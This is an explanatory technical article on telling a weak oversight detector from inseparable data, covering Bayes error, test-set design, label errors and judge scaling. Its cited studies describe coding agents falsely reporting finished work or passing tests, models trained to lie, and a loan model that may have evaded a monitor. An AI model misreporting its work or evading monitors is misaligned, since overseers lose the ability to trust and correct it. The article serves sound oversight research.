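# Weak Detector or Inseparable Data: Diagnosing an Oversight Signal That Fails

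## Two reasons an oversight signal can fail

Developers and operators of AI systems can rarely check by hand everything their systems do, so they rely on oversight signals. An oversight signal is a score or verdict on an AI system's behaviour. They use it to train the system, to monitor it once it is running, or to block an action before it takes effect. A second program, the detector, usually produces the signal.

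A detector can be a classifier, a reward model or a judge. A classifier learns from labelled examples ("good", "bad") and then labels new ones. A reward model returns a numerical score; developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train an AI system towards answers that score highly. A judge is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to assess another system's work. Any of these serves as a monitor when it runs alongside a system in use. Each takes in some record of a case, such as the final answer, a log of commands or a written chain of reasoning. This record, the overseer's input, rarely covers everything that happened.

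A detector may do little better than guessing for two reasons. It may be weak, missing evidence that the input contains, or the data may be inseparable, meaning that good and bad behaviour look the same in the input and no detector can tell them apart. Both problems can produce the same poor score. More training data or a larger model may fix a weak detector, but neither will help if the data are inseparable. In that case, the overseer needs a different kind of record.

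### A coding agent's report

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. When it finishes, it writes a report saying, for example, that it has made the fix and the tests pass. A developer who has not followed each step uses the report to decide whether to accept the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real sessions and compared them with the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

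Agents more often overstate what real tests establish than invent a test run. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents and has readable tool records for two of them. Those two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed them to the main repository, but the pull request that the user wanted to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, an agent reported "All tests passing" about a faulty function that it had never touched. The visible tests checked only that the code could be imported and that it handled an empty dictionary.

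How much an overseer can tell depends on which record it has. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An overseer can't tell from a sentence such as "I reviewed every file" whether it is true, so the researchers checked the tool records to see which files' contents had reached the model.

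A report's wording still provides some evidence of whether it is honest. *AgentSWE* (2026), which compares agents' final reports with the records of their work, lists nine reports that the records contradict. All nine claim completion, and none of the 21 reports that admit partial completion or failure is among them. An admission is therefore fairly good evidence that a report is honest, but a claim of success doesn't settle whether it is. Most oversight inputs are probably also somewhere between conclusive and useless, and measuring where they fall requires some probability theory.

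### The lowest possible error

In each case, the overseer receives an input x. Inputs from good cases follow one probability distribution, and inputs from bad cases follow another. If the two distributions overlap, the same x can come from either kind of behaviour. *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, the standard textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, attributes this to an observation that does not fully describe the process behind it.

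Let p(x) be the probability that a case is bad, given that its input is x. It depends on the two distributions and also on how common bad behaviour is overall. The best possible rule flags a case when p(x) is above one half. On input x this rule is wrong with probability p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller, and no cleverness in the detector reduces that figure. The average over all inputs is the Bayes error:

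Bayes error = mean of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, define the Bayes error as the lowest error any classifier can reach, and use this formula as an equivalent. The Bayes error is zero when the two distributions do not overlap.

A second formula links the Bayes error to the distance between the distributions. Total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

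TV = ½ × sum over x of |P(x among good cases) − P(x among bad cases)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, write the Bayes error as half the total of p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ − |p₁f₁ − p₂f₂|, where f₁ and f₂ are the two distributions and p₁ and p₂ the shares of the two classes. When the classes are balanced, both shares are ½. The first two terms then add up to 1 and the last one to TV, which leaves

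Bayes error = (1 − TV) / 2

When two behaviours have a total variation distance (TV) of 0, the error is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the behaviours are inseparable in the strict sense.

Suppose an agent's report takes one of three forms: A admits a remaining problem, B lists the changes, and C claims that everything works. Half of all reports describe honest work and half describe faked work, and the overseer sees only the form.

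| Form | Share of honest reports | Share of faked reports | Chance that this form is faked | Errors of the best rule, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.40. The other method gives the same answer: the differences between the two middle columns are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, half their sum is 0.2, and (1 − 0.2)/2 is 0.40. A rule that flags only form C reaches this limit. It wrongly flags 10% of honest reports and misses 70% of faked ones. A larger model would do no better, since it would have the same three forms.

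Error rates mislead when one class is rare. If only one report in ten is faked, even reports of form C are faked just a quarter of the time, so the best rule calls every report honest. Its error rate is 0.10, down from 0.40, although the reports are no more informative than before. Many researchers therefore prefer AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of bad cases. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the three-form report, the best possible AUROC is 0.63.

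### Where the rest of the error comes from

A real detector usually errs more often than the Bayes error requires. Learning theory splits the excess into three parts, and *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) gives the split as an exact sum:

detector's error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error occurs when the detector's model class is too narrow to express the right rule. Estimation error comes from too little data, because training fits the sample rather than the whole distribution. Optimization error occurs when training stops short of the best fit to the sample. A wider model class lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample.

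An overseer who tests a detector on fresh cases measures only its total error, which can be badly misleading. Suppose that we record whether an agent claims in its report to have run the tests and whether the log shows a test run, and that all four combinations are equally common. The report is accurate when these two facts agree and inaccurate when they differ, so inaccuracy is their exclusive-or.

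A linear classifier gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up. Neither fact helps by itself, because accurate and inaccurate reports are equally likely to claim a test run, and their logs are equally likely to show one. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, therefore learns zero for both weights and assigns every report a 50% chance of being inaccurate. No other choice of weights gives an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC slightly overstates the failure here, since a well-placed cut-off can still catch one of the two combinations that mark a report as inaccurate and reduce the error to 25%. The Bayes error is zero, however, because a rule that compares the two facts never errs, and a small decision tree can express that rule.

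Without the log, a detector can use only the report's claim about a test run. Half of the accurate reports and half of the inaccurate ones claim a test run, so the TV is 0 and the Bayes error is 50%. Every detector now has an AUROC of 0.5, as the linear classifier did when it had both facts. An overseer could not tell the two situations apart from the score alone. Engineers face the same problem in fault detection. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) warn in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* that it can be "incredibly difficult" to recognise when the classifier's design is not the issue.

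*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a real case of the confusion. It studies customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that measures success by comparing the final state of a database with the state the task called for, regardless of what the agent claims. Five language models acted as judges, under five different instructions, and tried to separate false claims of success from true successes. Their best AUROC was 0.640, even though some judges also had the full task specification. A logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs reached 0.849 on tasks absent from its training data, so the judges were weak detectors. An overseer who saw only the judges' results might well have concluded that the conversations contained little more usable signal, since 0.640 is almost exactly the ceiling of the three-form report.

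The gap may be overstated for two reasons. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Advani also selected the false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully", but did not filter the true successes this way, which gives a word-counting classifier an advantage. When he hid the thirty most telling trigger words, a classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.001. A classifier trained without the closing message still reached 0.924, against 0.934 for one trained on that message alone (both on an easier split of the data). The labelling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. His higher figure of 0.95, on a second benchmark called AppWorld, measures something different, because there he compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted.

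Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, giving one model, GPT-6 Astra, the same reports and work records under two sets of instructions. The model caught 59.71% of unfaithful claims when simply asked whether it could find any, and 86.98% when given a procedure for checking each claim against the records, based on a catalogue of common misreports. A larger share of its alarms were also correct with the procedure. The same team wrote the catalogue and the labels, so shared criteria may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the model left a good deal of usable evidence in the records unused under the plain instruction. A judge needs no training run of its own, but the split of the error still loosely applies to it, because the instruction determines which of many possible rules the model carries out, and that rule will be poor if the instruction is.

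### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

In all these cases, a better detector showed that the earlier one was weak. Suppose a detector errs on 200 of 1,000 fresh cases, of which 500 are good and 500 are bad. The Bayes error cannot exceed the error of any actual classifier, so it is at most about 20%, or 22.5% with an allowance for sampling error. By the formula for balanced classes, the TV is then at least 0.55. This bound is a property of the data, so it holds even if the overseer discards the detector. It does require correct labels and test cases that were not used in training.

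Suppose instead that the detector errs on 480 of the 1,000. The Bayes error could then be anywhere from zero to about 48%. Ten more detectors with similarly high error rates would not narrow this range much, because each gives only another upper limit.

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) state a theorem showing that this problem has no general solution. For every sample size and every method of learning, there is a distribution on which perfect classification is possible but the method's expected error stays above a fixed constant. For example, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each given a fixed label by a single coin toss. The input then determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. But a training sample of a thousand cases covers at most one input in a thousand, and on the rest every method is right only about half the time.

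The theorem concerns the worst case. Agent reports probably do not look like a million coin tosses, and inseparability becomes more believable when many strong and dissimilar detectors fail. If someone could put upper bounds on the three excess terms, subtracting those bounds from the detector's error would give a lower bound on the Bayes error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results of this type, but the guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and the function to be learned, such as its smoothness. Nobody knows how to check such assumptions for a coding agent's reports. Evidence of inseparability therefore has to come from an argument about how the inputs arise, or from methods that estimate the Bayes error without relying on one detector's score.

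An overseer with a failed detector can therefore reach one of four verdicts.

- Weak detector. Another detector, within the overseer's means, has a clearly lower error on the same inputs.
- Separable, but not by feasible means. The two distributions differ, perhaps completely, but no computation that the overseer could afford brings the difference out. Encryption works this way: an encrypted message and its key fix the content, yet without the key no practical program recovers it.
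- Inseparable from these inputs. Good and bad behaviour give the overseer's input the same distribution. The three-form report falls short of this, with its TV of 0.2, but an overseer who needs an error below 10% is no better off with it. The words "from these inputs" matter, because the claim about a test run was worthless alone and decisive next to the log.
- Undetermined. Detectors have failed, and nobody has yet produced a better one or shown that the distributions overlap. Without the word-counting classifier, the judges' 0.640 on tau2-bench would have supported this verdict and no other.

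## Stating the claim and building the test set

"The reward model can't tell faked work from honest work" is a complaint, and nobody can test it as it stands. It leaves open what the reward model receives, what counts as faked, which tasks the reports come from, how to count errors, and how small a difference would still be useful. A testable version settles all five points in advance:

> No detector given only an agent's final report, without the task description or the log, can separate false reports from accurate ones with a balanced error below 45% on the tasks that one company's developers assigned in September.

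Balanced error is the average of the share of good cases that a detector wrongly flags and the share of bad cases that it misses. The lowest possible balanced error is (1 − TV)/2, so the claim amounts to a TV of at most 0.10. Reports like those in the three-form example would refute the claim, because flagging form C gives a balanced error of 40%.

The claim allows a small difference because no finite sample can distinguish a TV of 0 from a TV of 0.001. An overseer must choose this tolerance before seeing any results, since the choice can decide the outcome. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) tests datasets by measuring usable information, which is how many bits of information about a label a given family of models can extract from an input. It usually treats anything below 0.01 bits as zero. One test checked whether the text in a set of tweets labelled for hate speech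 held any usable information beyond its offensive words. It did at a tolerance of 0.01 bits, but not at 0.1.

### What the detector receives, and from which cases

A small change to the input can reverse the conclusion. In July 2026 EleutherAI, a research group, entered a contest to detect lies by language models and also built a test in which detection looked impossible. The researchers asked a model several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the other 60. Three judge models still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

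The replies alone have a TV of 0, but the judges also saw the questions, and language models tend to know the same things. Whether a small judge model knew the right answer to a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions on which the judge's own knowledge was the same, the researchers could not distinguish the remaining separation from chance. The lies were therefore partly separable given the whole conversation, though inseparable given only the replies. An overseer who claims inseparability needs to record the exact text that the detector receives, including any instructions and background information. In *Did you lie?*, for example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) removed the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before showing transcripts to a judge, because it could contain an order to lie.

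The set of cases matters just as much, because it can determine whether a claim like "the judge can detect lies" holds. The contest organisers' baseline judge detected lies well on one validation set, with a mean AUROC of 0.961, but did little better than chance on the other, where its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on the model under test.

### Rare behaviour and the choice of error measure

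The plain error rate is misleading when 10% of reports are faked, and even more so when 1% are. In the three-form example, 10,000 reports would then include 30 faked and 990 honest ones of form C, so a report of form C has about a 3% chance (30/1,020) of being faked. The best rule still flags nothing, so it achieves the Bayes error of 1% without catching any faked reports.

Balanced error, like AUROC, does not depend on how rare faking is, so the rule that flags form C still has a balanced error of 40%. A third measure, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, is often closest to what an operator needs. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on 10% of honest reports, flagging every form C report catches 30% of faked ones. If the limit is 1%, the best option is to flag one in ten form C reports at random, which catches 3% of faked ones.

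With any of these measures, the overseer can build a test set that is half good and half bad, as long as each half fairly represents its class. This saves a lot of work, since 400 reports drawn at random would include only about four faked ones.

The same detector can score poorly on one measure and much better on another. Cooney, Africa and Irving tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on models trained to lie. Its median balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error) was 0.52, close to guessing, but its median AUROC was 0.75. They had set the cut-off on ordinary answers, and it evidently did not suit the new cases. Someone who saw only the balanced accuracy might have concluded that the lies were undetectable.

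A badly set cut-off can also make a detector look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues found that the code released with the original version of this probe calculated the cut-off from scores for single tokens (words or parts of words), although the probe judges an answer by its average score. Correcting the mistake lowered the detection rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2% at a supposed 1% false-alarm rate.

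### How many cases a null result needs

Suppose a test set has 200 good cases and 200 bad ones, and a detector classifies 200 of the 400 correctly. Its accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 45% to 55%. A true accuracy of 60% is therefore very unlikely for this detector, but 54% remains quite possible.

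The claim at the start of this section sets a limit of 55% accuracy, so 400 cases are barely enough, and only if the detector scores almost exactly 50%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases, and narrowing it to plus or minus one percentage point requires about 9,600. Even then, the interval describes only one detector, and a better one may exist.

AUROC is also noisy on small test sets. With 200 cases in each class, a detector that guesses at random will score between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples. With 60 in each class, as in EleutherAI's trivia test, the range is about 0.40 to 0.60, so the judges' scores were probably not luck. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more cases. A detector that raises no false alarms on 200 honest cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and estimating a rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points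 takes about 3,000 honest cases.

These figures assume independent cases, but agent reports often aren't independent. If 400 reports come from 40 tasks, ten from each, a detector that misjudges one report on a task may well misjudge the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between its results on the same task, the 400 reports give about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 9 points either side. Adding tasks usually narrows the interval more than collecting more reports on each task.

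Trying many detectors on the same cases creates the opposite risk, that one will succeed by luck. The contest's datasets had 400 cases each, and two EleutherAI researchers built about 290 detectors in roughly a month. If all 290 had guessed at random, around seven would have scored 55% or more on any given balanced set. An overseer should therefore test the chosen detector on cases that were not used to choose it.

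### Where the ground truth can come from

The labels have to rest on evidence that the detector doesn't receive. Researchers can get such evidence by planting the behaviour: they instruct or train a model to misbehave in some cases and not in others, so they know which cases are bad. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a suite of such settings, in which models produce statements they believe to be false. Planting gives an overseer as many bad cases as needed, but these may not resemble the ones that arise on their own.

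When work has a checkable result, the overseer can run hidden tests that the agent never saw and compare the outcome with the agent's report. But tests catch only the faults they cover. In DecepEval, the agent whose visible tests all passed had never touched the faulty function. An overseer can also wait for later outcomes, such as a bug report or a reversed change. These reflect what matters in practice, but they arrive late, and a case that nobody investigated can easily be mistaken for a good one.

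Expert review with extra access is slower but more flexible, because reviewers can judge claims that no test covers. Yang and colleagues used it to compare coding agents' reports with the agents' own records. Reviewers make mistakes too, so it helps to have two people label some of the same cases independently. For an important test set, an overseer would benefit from combining these methods and looking closely at the cases where they conflict.

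### Labels that depend on what a model believes

To judge whether a report is deceptive, researchers need to know what the model believed or was trying to do, as well as whether the report is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

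Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications under biased rewards, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model described disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which could reflect a plan to fool the monitor or a learned habit. One way to distinguish the two is to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

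Role-play is another difficulty. The honesty benchmark MASK includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and calm expression, as if it were writing fiction. MASK's rules count this response as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

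A prompt can also change what a model believes. The usual way to label a lie is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and look for a contradiction. This works only if the model's belief stays the same. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim, but after MASK prompts, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief, in which case its answer was not a lie.

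These objections are strong when the claim concerns intent. They matter less to a developer who needs to know whether the tests passed, because the developer can define the bad behaviour as a mismatch between the report and the record. The drawback is that this definition counts honest mistakes as well as lies. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that such concrete targets may be far more tractable than strategic deception.

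Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it holds the belief it is supposed to be lying about. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and found limited evidence that most held such beliefs. One of the better-verified examples had learned to treat every user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, but on new prompts it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

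Errors of this kind have reached published datasets. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for lie detectors, includes a setting in which a model answers hazardous science questions correctly when the wording is harmless and wrongly when the user's purpose sounds harmful. The benchmark labels the wrong answers as lies. Cooney and colleagues asked a model trained not to refuse requests whether it agreed with the answers marked as correct. It disagreed in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

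If every disputed label were reversed, a perfect lie detector would score a balanced accuracy of only about 77% on these cases. The real effect is probably smaller, because a mistaken answer key doesn't always reverse the label, and the checking model also makes mistakes. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much the errors affect later results. They found far fewer errors in a separately generated version of the data that Wang and colleagues had used. The checker called only one label there outright wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed with it.

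*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports labelling problems in a collection of about 200,000 examples. The researchers first labelled responses as sycophantic (agreeing with a user against the evidence) if the model changed its answer after a hint. But models sometimes change answers at random, and every random change towards the user's opinion counted as sycophancy. When the researchers gave a judge, GPT-5, the full ground-truth information, about 25% of the labels changed. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, a perfect detector appears to err on 25% of cases, and a TV of 1 appears to be 0.5.

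Before choosing GPT-5, the researchers compared it with a human annotator. The two agreed on all ten sycophancy examples, eight of ten factual lies and six of ten cases from games. These samples are too small to estimate agreement precisely. Eight out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

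### When graders see only the overseer's input

Labels become circular when the people or models that assign them see only what the detector sees. Suppose graders read the reports in the three-form example and all distrust admissions, so they label form A as faked and forms B and C as honest. A detector can then reproduce every label from the form alone, so the TV and AUROC measured against these labels are both 1. But the same detector flags 60% of the truly honest reports and misses 60% of the truly faked ones, which is worse than guessing at random.

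More graders would not help, because they would all be fooled in the same way and their agreement would only make the labels look more reliable. If graders disagree about the same input, as people who rate answers for reward models often do, the data can look less separable than they are. In both cases, the detector's score measures how well it predicts the graders' labels, so the overseer learns little about the behaviour itself.

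A test set can be partly circular. Some researchers label a case as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning mentions an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this counts all unspoken deception as benign, so a detector that spots talk of deception will seem to catch every case. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A judge that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on their trained models, well above the other detectors. They attribute part of its lead to how they selected the cases.

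They also describe a circularity that is harder to avoid. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that some method has confirmed. A detector that does well on these lies may do worse on lies that nobody has found a way to confirm.

### Shortcuts and how to control for them

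Even with correct labels, a detector can succeed for a reason that has nothing to do with the behaviour. If all the honest reports in a test set come from one agent and all the faked ones from another, a detector only has to recognise each agent's style. Differences in length or prompt template between the honest and faked reports can have the same effect. The detector's success proves that honest and faked reports are separable in the test set, but they may not be separable in the cases the claim is about.

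This can easily happen with the data of Hopkins and colleagues. In one chess example, the prompt for the honest case describes a strong chess program, while the prompt for the lie threatens the model with deletion if it plays too well. A detector could learn to spot the threat and ignore the answer. The researchers trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely above the score they got by simply asking a model to detect the lies.

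The pattern of transfer also suggested that the detectors had learned shortcuts. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, though they add that some labels may be wrong and that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. Because the detectors may have learned the wrong features, their low scores on new types of lies don't show that those lies are inseparable from honest answers.

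Splitting the data by source is one of the main controls. The overseer trains the detector on some agents, tasks or prompt templates and tests it on others, so a shortcut that works for only one source doesn't help on the test set. A random split leaves the same shortcuts in both the training and test sets.

Matched pairs address the problem earlier, when the test set is built. Each bad case is paired with a good one that has the same task, agent and instructions, and preferably a similar length. EleutherAI's trivia test went further and used identical replies, but it left the questions unmatched, and the judges exploited the differences between the questions.

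A third control is a detector that sees only the suspected shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tried this on paired Reddit comments, in which the comment with more upvotes counts as the better one. The full text gave their model 0.117 bits of usable information about which comment had more upvotes. The difference in length alone gave 0.066 bits, more than half as much. They then repeated the shorter comment until the two were equally long, and 0.031 bits remained. The text therefore held some information beyond length, but a reward model trained on these pairs could do fairly well by preferring the longer comment. Word rarity, another suspected shortcut, gave only 0.006 bits, below their tolerance.

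Controls can remove useful evidence. If agents pad their reports when they have little real work to describe, length is evidence of faking, and matching on length would hide a difference the overseer could use. A feature is a shortcut only if its link with the behaviour would not hold in the cases the claim covers. If nobody knows whether it would hold, the overseer can report the detector's score both with and without the feature.

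## Strengthening the detector: more data, larger models, other model classes

An overseer with a precise claim and a trustworthy test set can try to refute the claim by building better detectors. One detector with clearly lower error is enough. Starting with the checks that take the least work helps, because a fault in an early step can make every later result meaningless.

### Planting an easy signal

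A software fault can produce the same score as inseparable data. If a script cuts off long reports, mixes up the labels or passes the detector an empty field, the detector can do no better than chance. To rule this out, the overseer runs a positive control by planting an easy signal and checking that the detector finds it.

The overseer can build the control by replacing each report's true label with one chosen by coin toss. The reports then contain no evidence about their labels, so every detector should have a balanced error near 50% on fresh cases. A much lower error means the labels are leaking into the input, perhaps through a file name or a duplicated report. Next, the overseer adds a fixed phrase to every report labelled bad. A working detector's error should now fall almost to zero.

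A fainter signal tests how sensitive the detector is. If the phrase goes into only 20% of the bad reports, the TV is 0.2, as in the three-form example, and the lowest possible balanced error is 40%. If it goes into 10% of them, the lowest possible error is 45%, the same limit as in the claim about final reports. A detector that finds the phrase at 20% but not at 10% is too insensitive to test that claim.

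Putting the phrase at the end of the longest reports will show whether the script truncates them. The overseer can also use two phrases and label a report bad when it contains exactly one of them. A linear classifier cannot learn this exclusive-or rule, but a fine-tuned language model should. A detector that passes all these controls may still miss a natural signal, because faked reports can differ from honest ones in ways nobody thought to plant.

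### Fitting the training set

The overseer then restores the true labels and checks whether the detector can label its own training cases correctly. If a large language model still gets 40% of them wrong after training, the training probably stopped too early or used poor settings, and more labels won't help. The exception is when the same input appears with both labels. In the three-form example, no rule based on the form alone can get its error rate much below 40%, even on its training set. Counting duplicate inputs with conflicting labels shows whether this is the cause.

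A perfect fit to the training data is little evidence that the classes are separable, because a large network can memorise random labels. Inseparable data would produce zero training error and 50% held-out error, but so would too few labels.

For simple detectors, the two scores together are more informative. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, describe a result by Amari and Murata about cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability that the detector gave to the correct label). Suppose that a classifier has d adjustable weights and that training chooses the weights that make the n labels most probable, as logistic regression does. When n is large,

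held-out loss ≈ H₀ + d/(2n)

training loss ≈ H₀ − d/(2n)

where H₀ is the lowest possible loss. The average of the two losses is therefore an estimate of H₀. For example, a logistic regression with 1,000 weights and 10,000 labels might have a training loss of 0.60 and a held-out loss of 0.70. A detector that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.693 (in natural logarithms), so the held-out result looks worthless. But the average is 0.65, which suggests that the input does contain some evidence and that more labels would bring it out.

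If the model class is too narrow to contain the right rule, H₀ becomes the loss of the nearest rule in the class. The formula also requires far more labels than weights, so it is not useful for a fine-tuned language model with billions of weights.

### From word counts to judges that reason

A detector that passes these checks and still fails may belong to the wrong model class. A linear classifier on word counts is a natural starting point because it takes minutes to train, and one beat five language-model judges in Advani's study. A fine-tuned language model takes more compute, but it can use word order and context and can combine facts. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict takes the most compute, but it can first redo a calculation or compare two passages. The comparison isolates the model class only if every detector receives the same input.

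Results on the RewardBench benchmark show how much the choice of detector can matter. A detector has to pick the better of two answers to the same request, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The "Chat Hard" part includes subtly flawed answers designed to mislead. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models on it with and without written reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested larger models trained specifically as judges.

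| Detector | Parameters | How it judges | Accuracy on Chat Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | Verdict only | 44.5% | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | Reasons first | 46.6% | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | Verdict only | 60.1% | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | Reasons first | 78.8% | Jayarao and colleagues |
| RRM-32B | 32 billion | Reasons first | 81.1% | *Reward Reasoning Model* |
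| DirectJudge-32B | 32 billion | Verdict only | 85.1% | *Reward Reasoning Model* |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Numerical score | 89.9% | *Reward Reasoning Model* |

The two sources may differ in procedure, since Jayarao and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but this can't explain a range from 45% to 90%. An overseer with only the smallest model would have seen results worse than guessing, with almost no benefit from reasoning, and might have given up on data that a larger model separates well.

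Comparing RRM-32B with DirectJudge-32B is a fairer test of reasoning, because the two models share a base model, training data and inputs. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's maths and coding pairs from 90.9% to 98.3%, removing about four fifths of the errors. It lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by four points, and raised accuracy over the whole benchmark by less than one point. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge can check an answer by working through the problem. In another test, on pairs of maths answers with only one correct answer in each pair, RRM-32B scored 94.3%, while a version of the Skywork model that leads the table scored 46.2%.

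Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model. It averaged 77.4% over three benchmarks when trained on verdicts alone and 81.2% when trained to reason. The reasoning model had also learned from stronger models' explanations, but these do not account for the gain, since the verdict-only model reached only 77.8% when it was first trained on them too. However, the two models also differed in their final training method, and most of the improvement came from one benchmark.

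A judge may reason well and still express its conclusion badly. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors built on the same 4-billion-parameter model. They measured how well each ranked answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. A model that produced a numerical score directly reached 0.673. One that reasoned and then wrote its score as text reached 0.588, but when a numerical scorer read the reasoning as well as the answers, the combination reached 0.712. The researchers had first discarded the 40% of examples that simple text features predicted most easily, which may have put the direct scorer at a disadvantage. The direct scorer was still the best detector on the safety examples, at 0.929 against 0.850 for the combination.

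Researchers disagree about whether larger or smaller judges gain more from reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained models to reason as judges and found that the benefit grew between 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that reasoning models overtake direct scorers only above about 14 billion. But in *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on images as well as text, reasoning clearly helped models of 8 billion parameters and did little for those of about 30 billion. The findings may differ because *Multi-Crit* mostly compares existing models with reasoning switched on and off, rather than training them to reason as judges. An overseer can't predict the outcome from these results and needs to test judges with and without reasoning at more than one size.

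The instruction is also worth varying. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.2% with a plain instruction, 87.7% when it reasoned first, and 95.3% with a written list of criteria and no reasoning. The same kind of list lowered the smallest model's score from 47.8% to 44.0%.

### Varying data and model size separately

If the best detector still fails, the overseer can train it at three model sizes, using, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labels for each, and plot the held-out error of all nine versions. If the error falls as labels increase, that points to estimation error. If it falls with model size at a fixed number of labels, that suggests the smaller model was too limited. Changing both at once would leave the cause of any improvement unclear.

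*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers a good template for the design. The researchers used a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels, and trained reward models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate it. In the main experiment, they increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, adding prompts in a fixed order. Because the labels come from a known function of the input with no added noise, any remaining error would come from the detector, so a set-up like this can also serve as a demanding positive control. The study measured how much the small models improved the choice of answers, not how often they erred.

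Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. For coding agents, 16,000 labelled reports from 40 tasks would similarly be a much narrower sample than 16,000 from 4,000 tasks.

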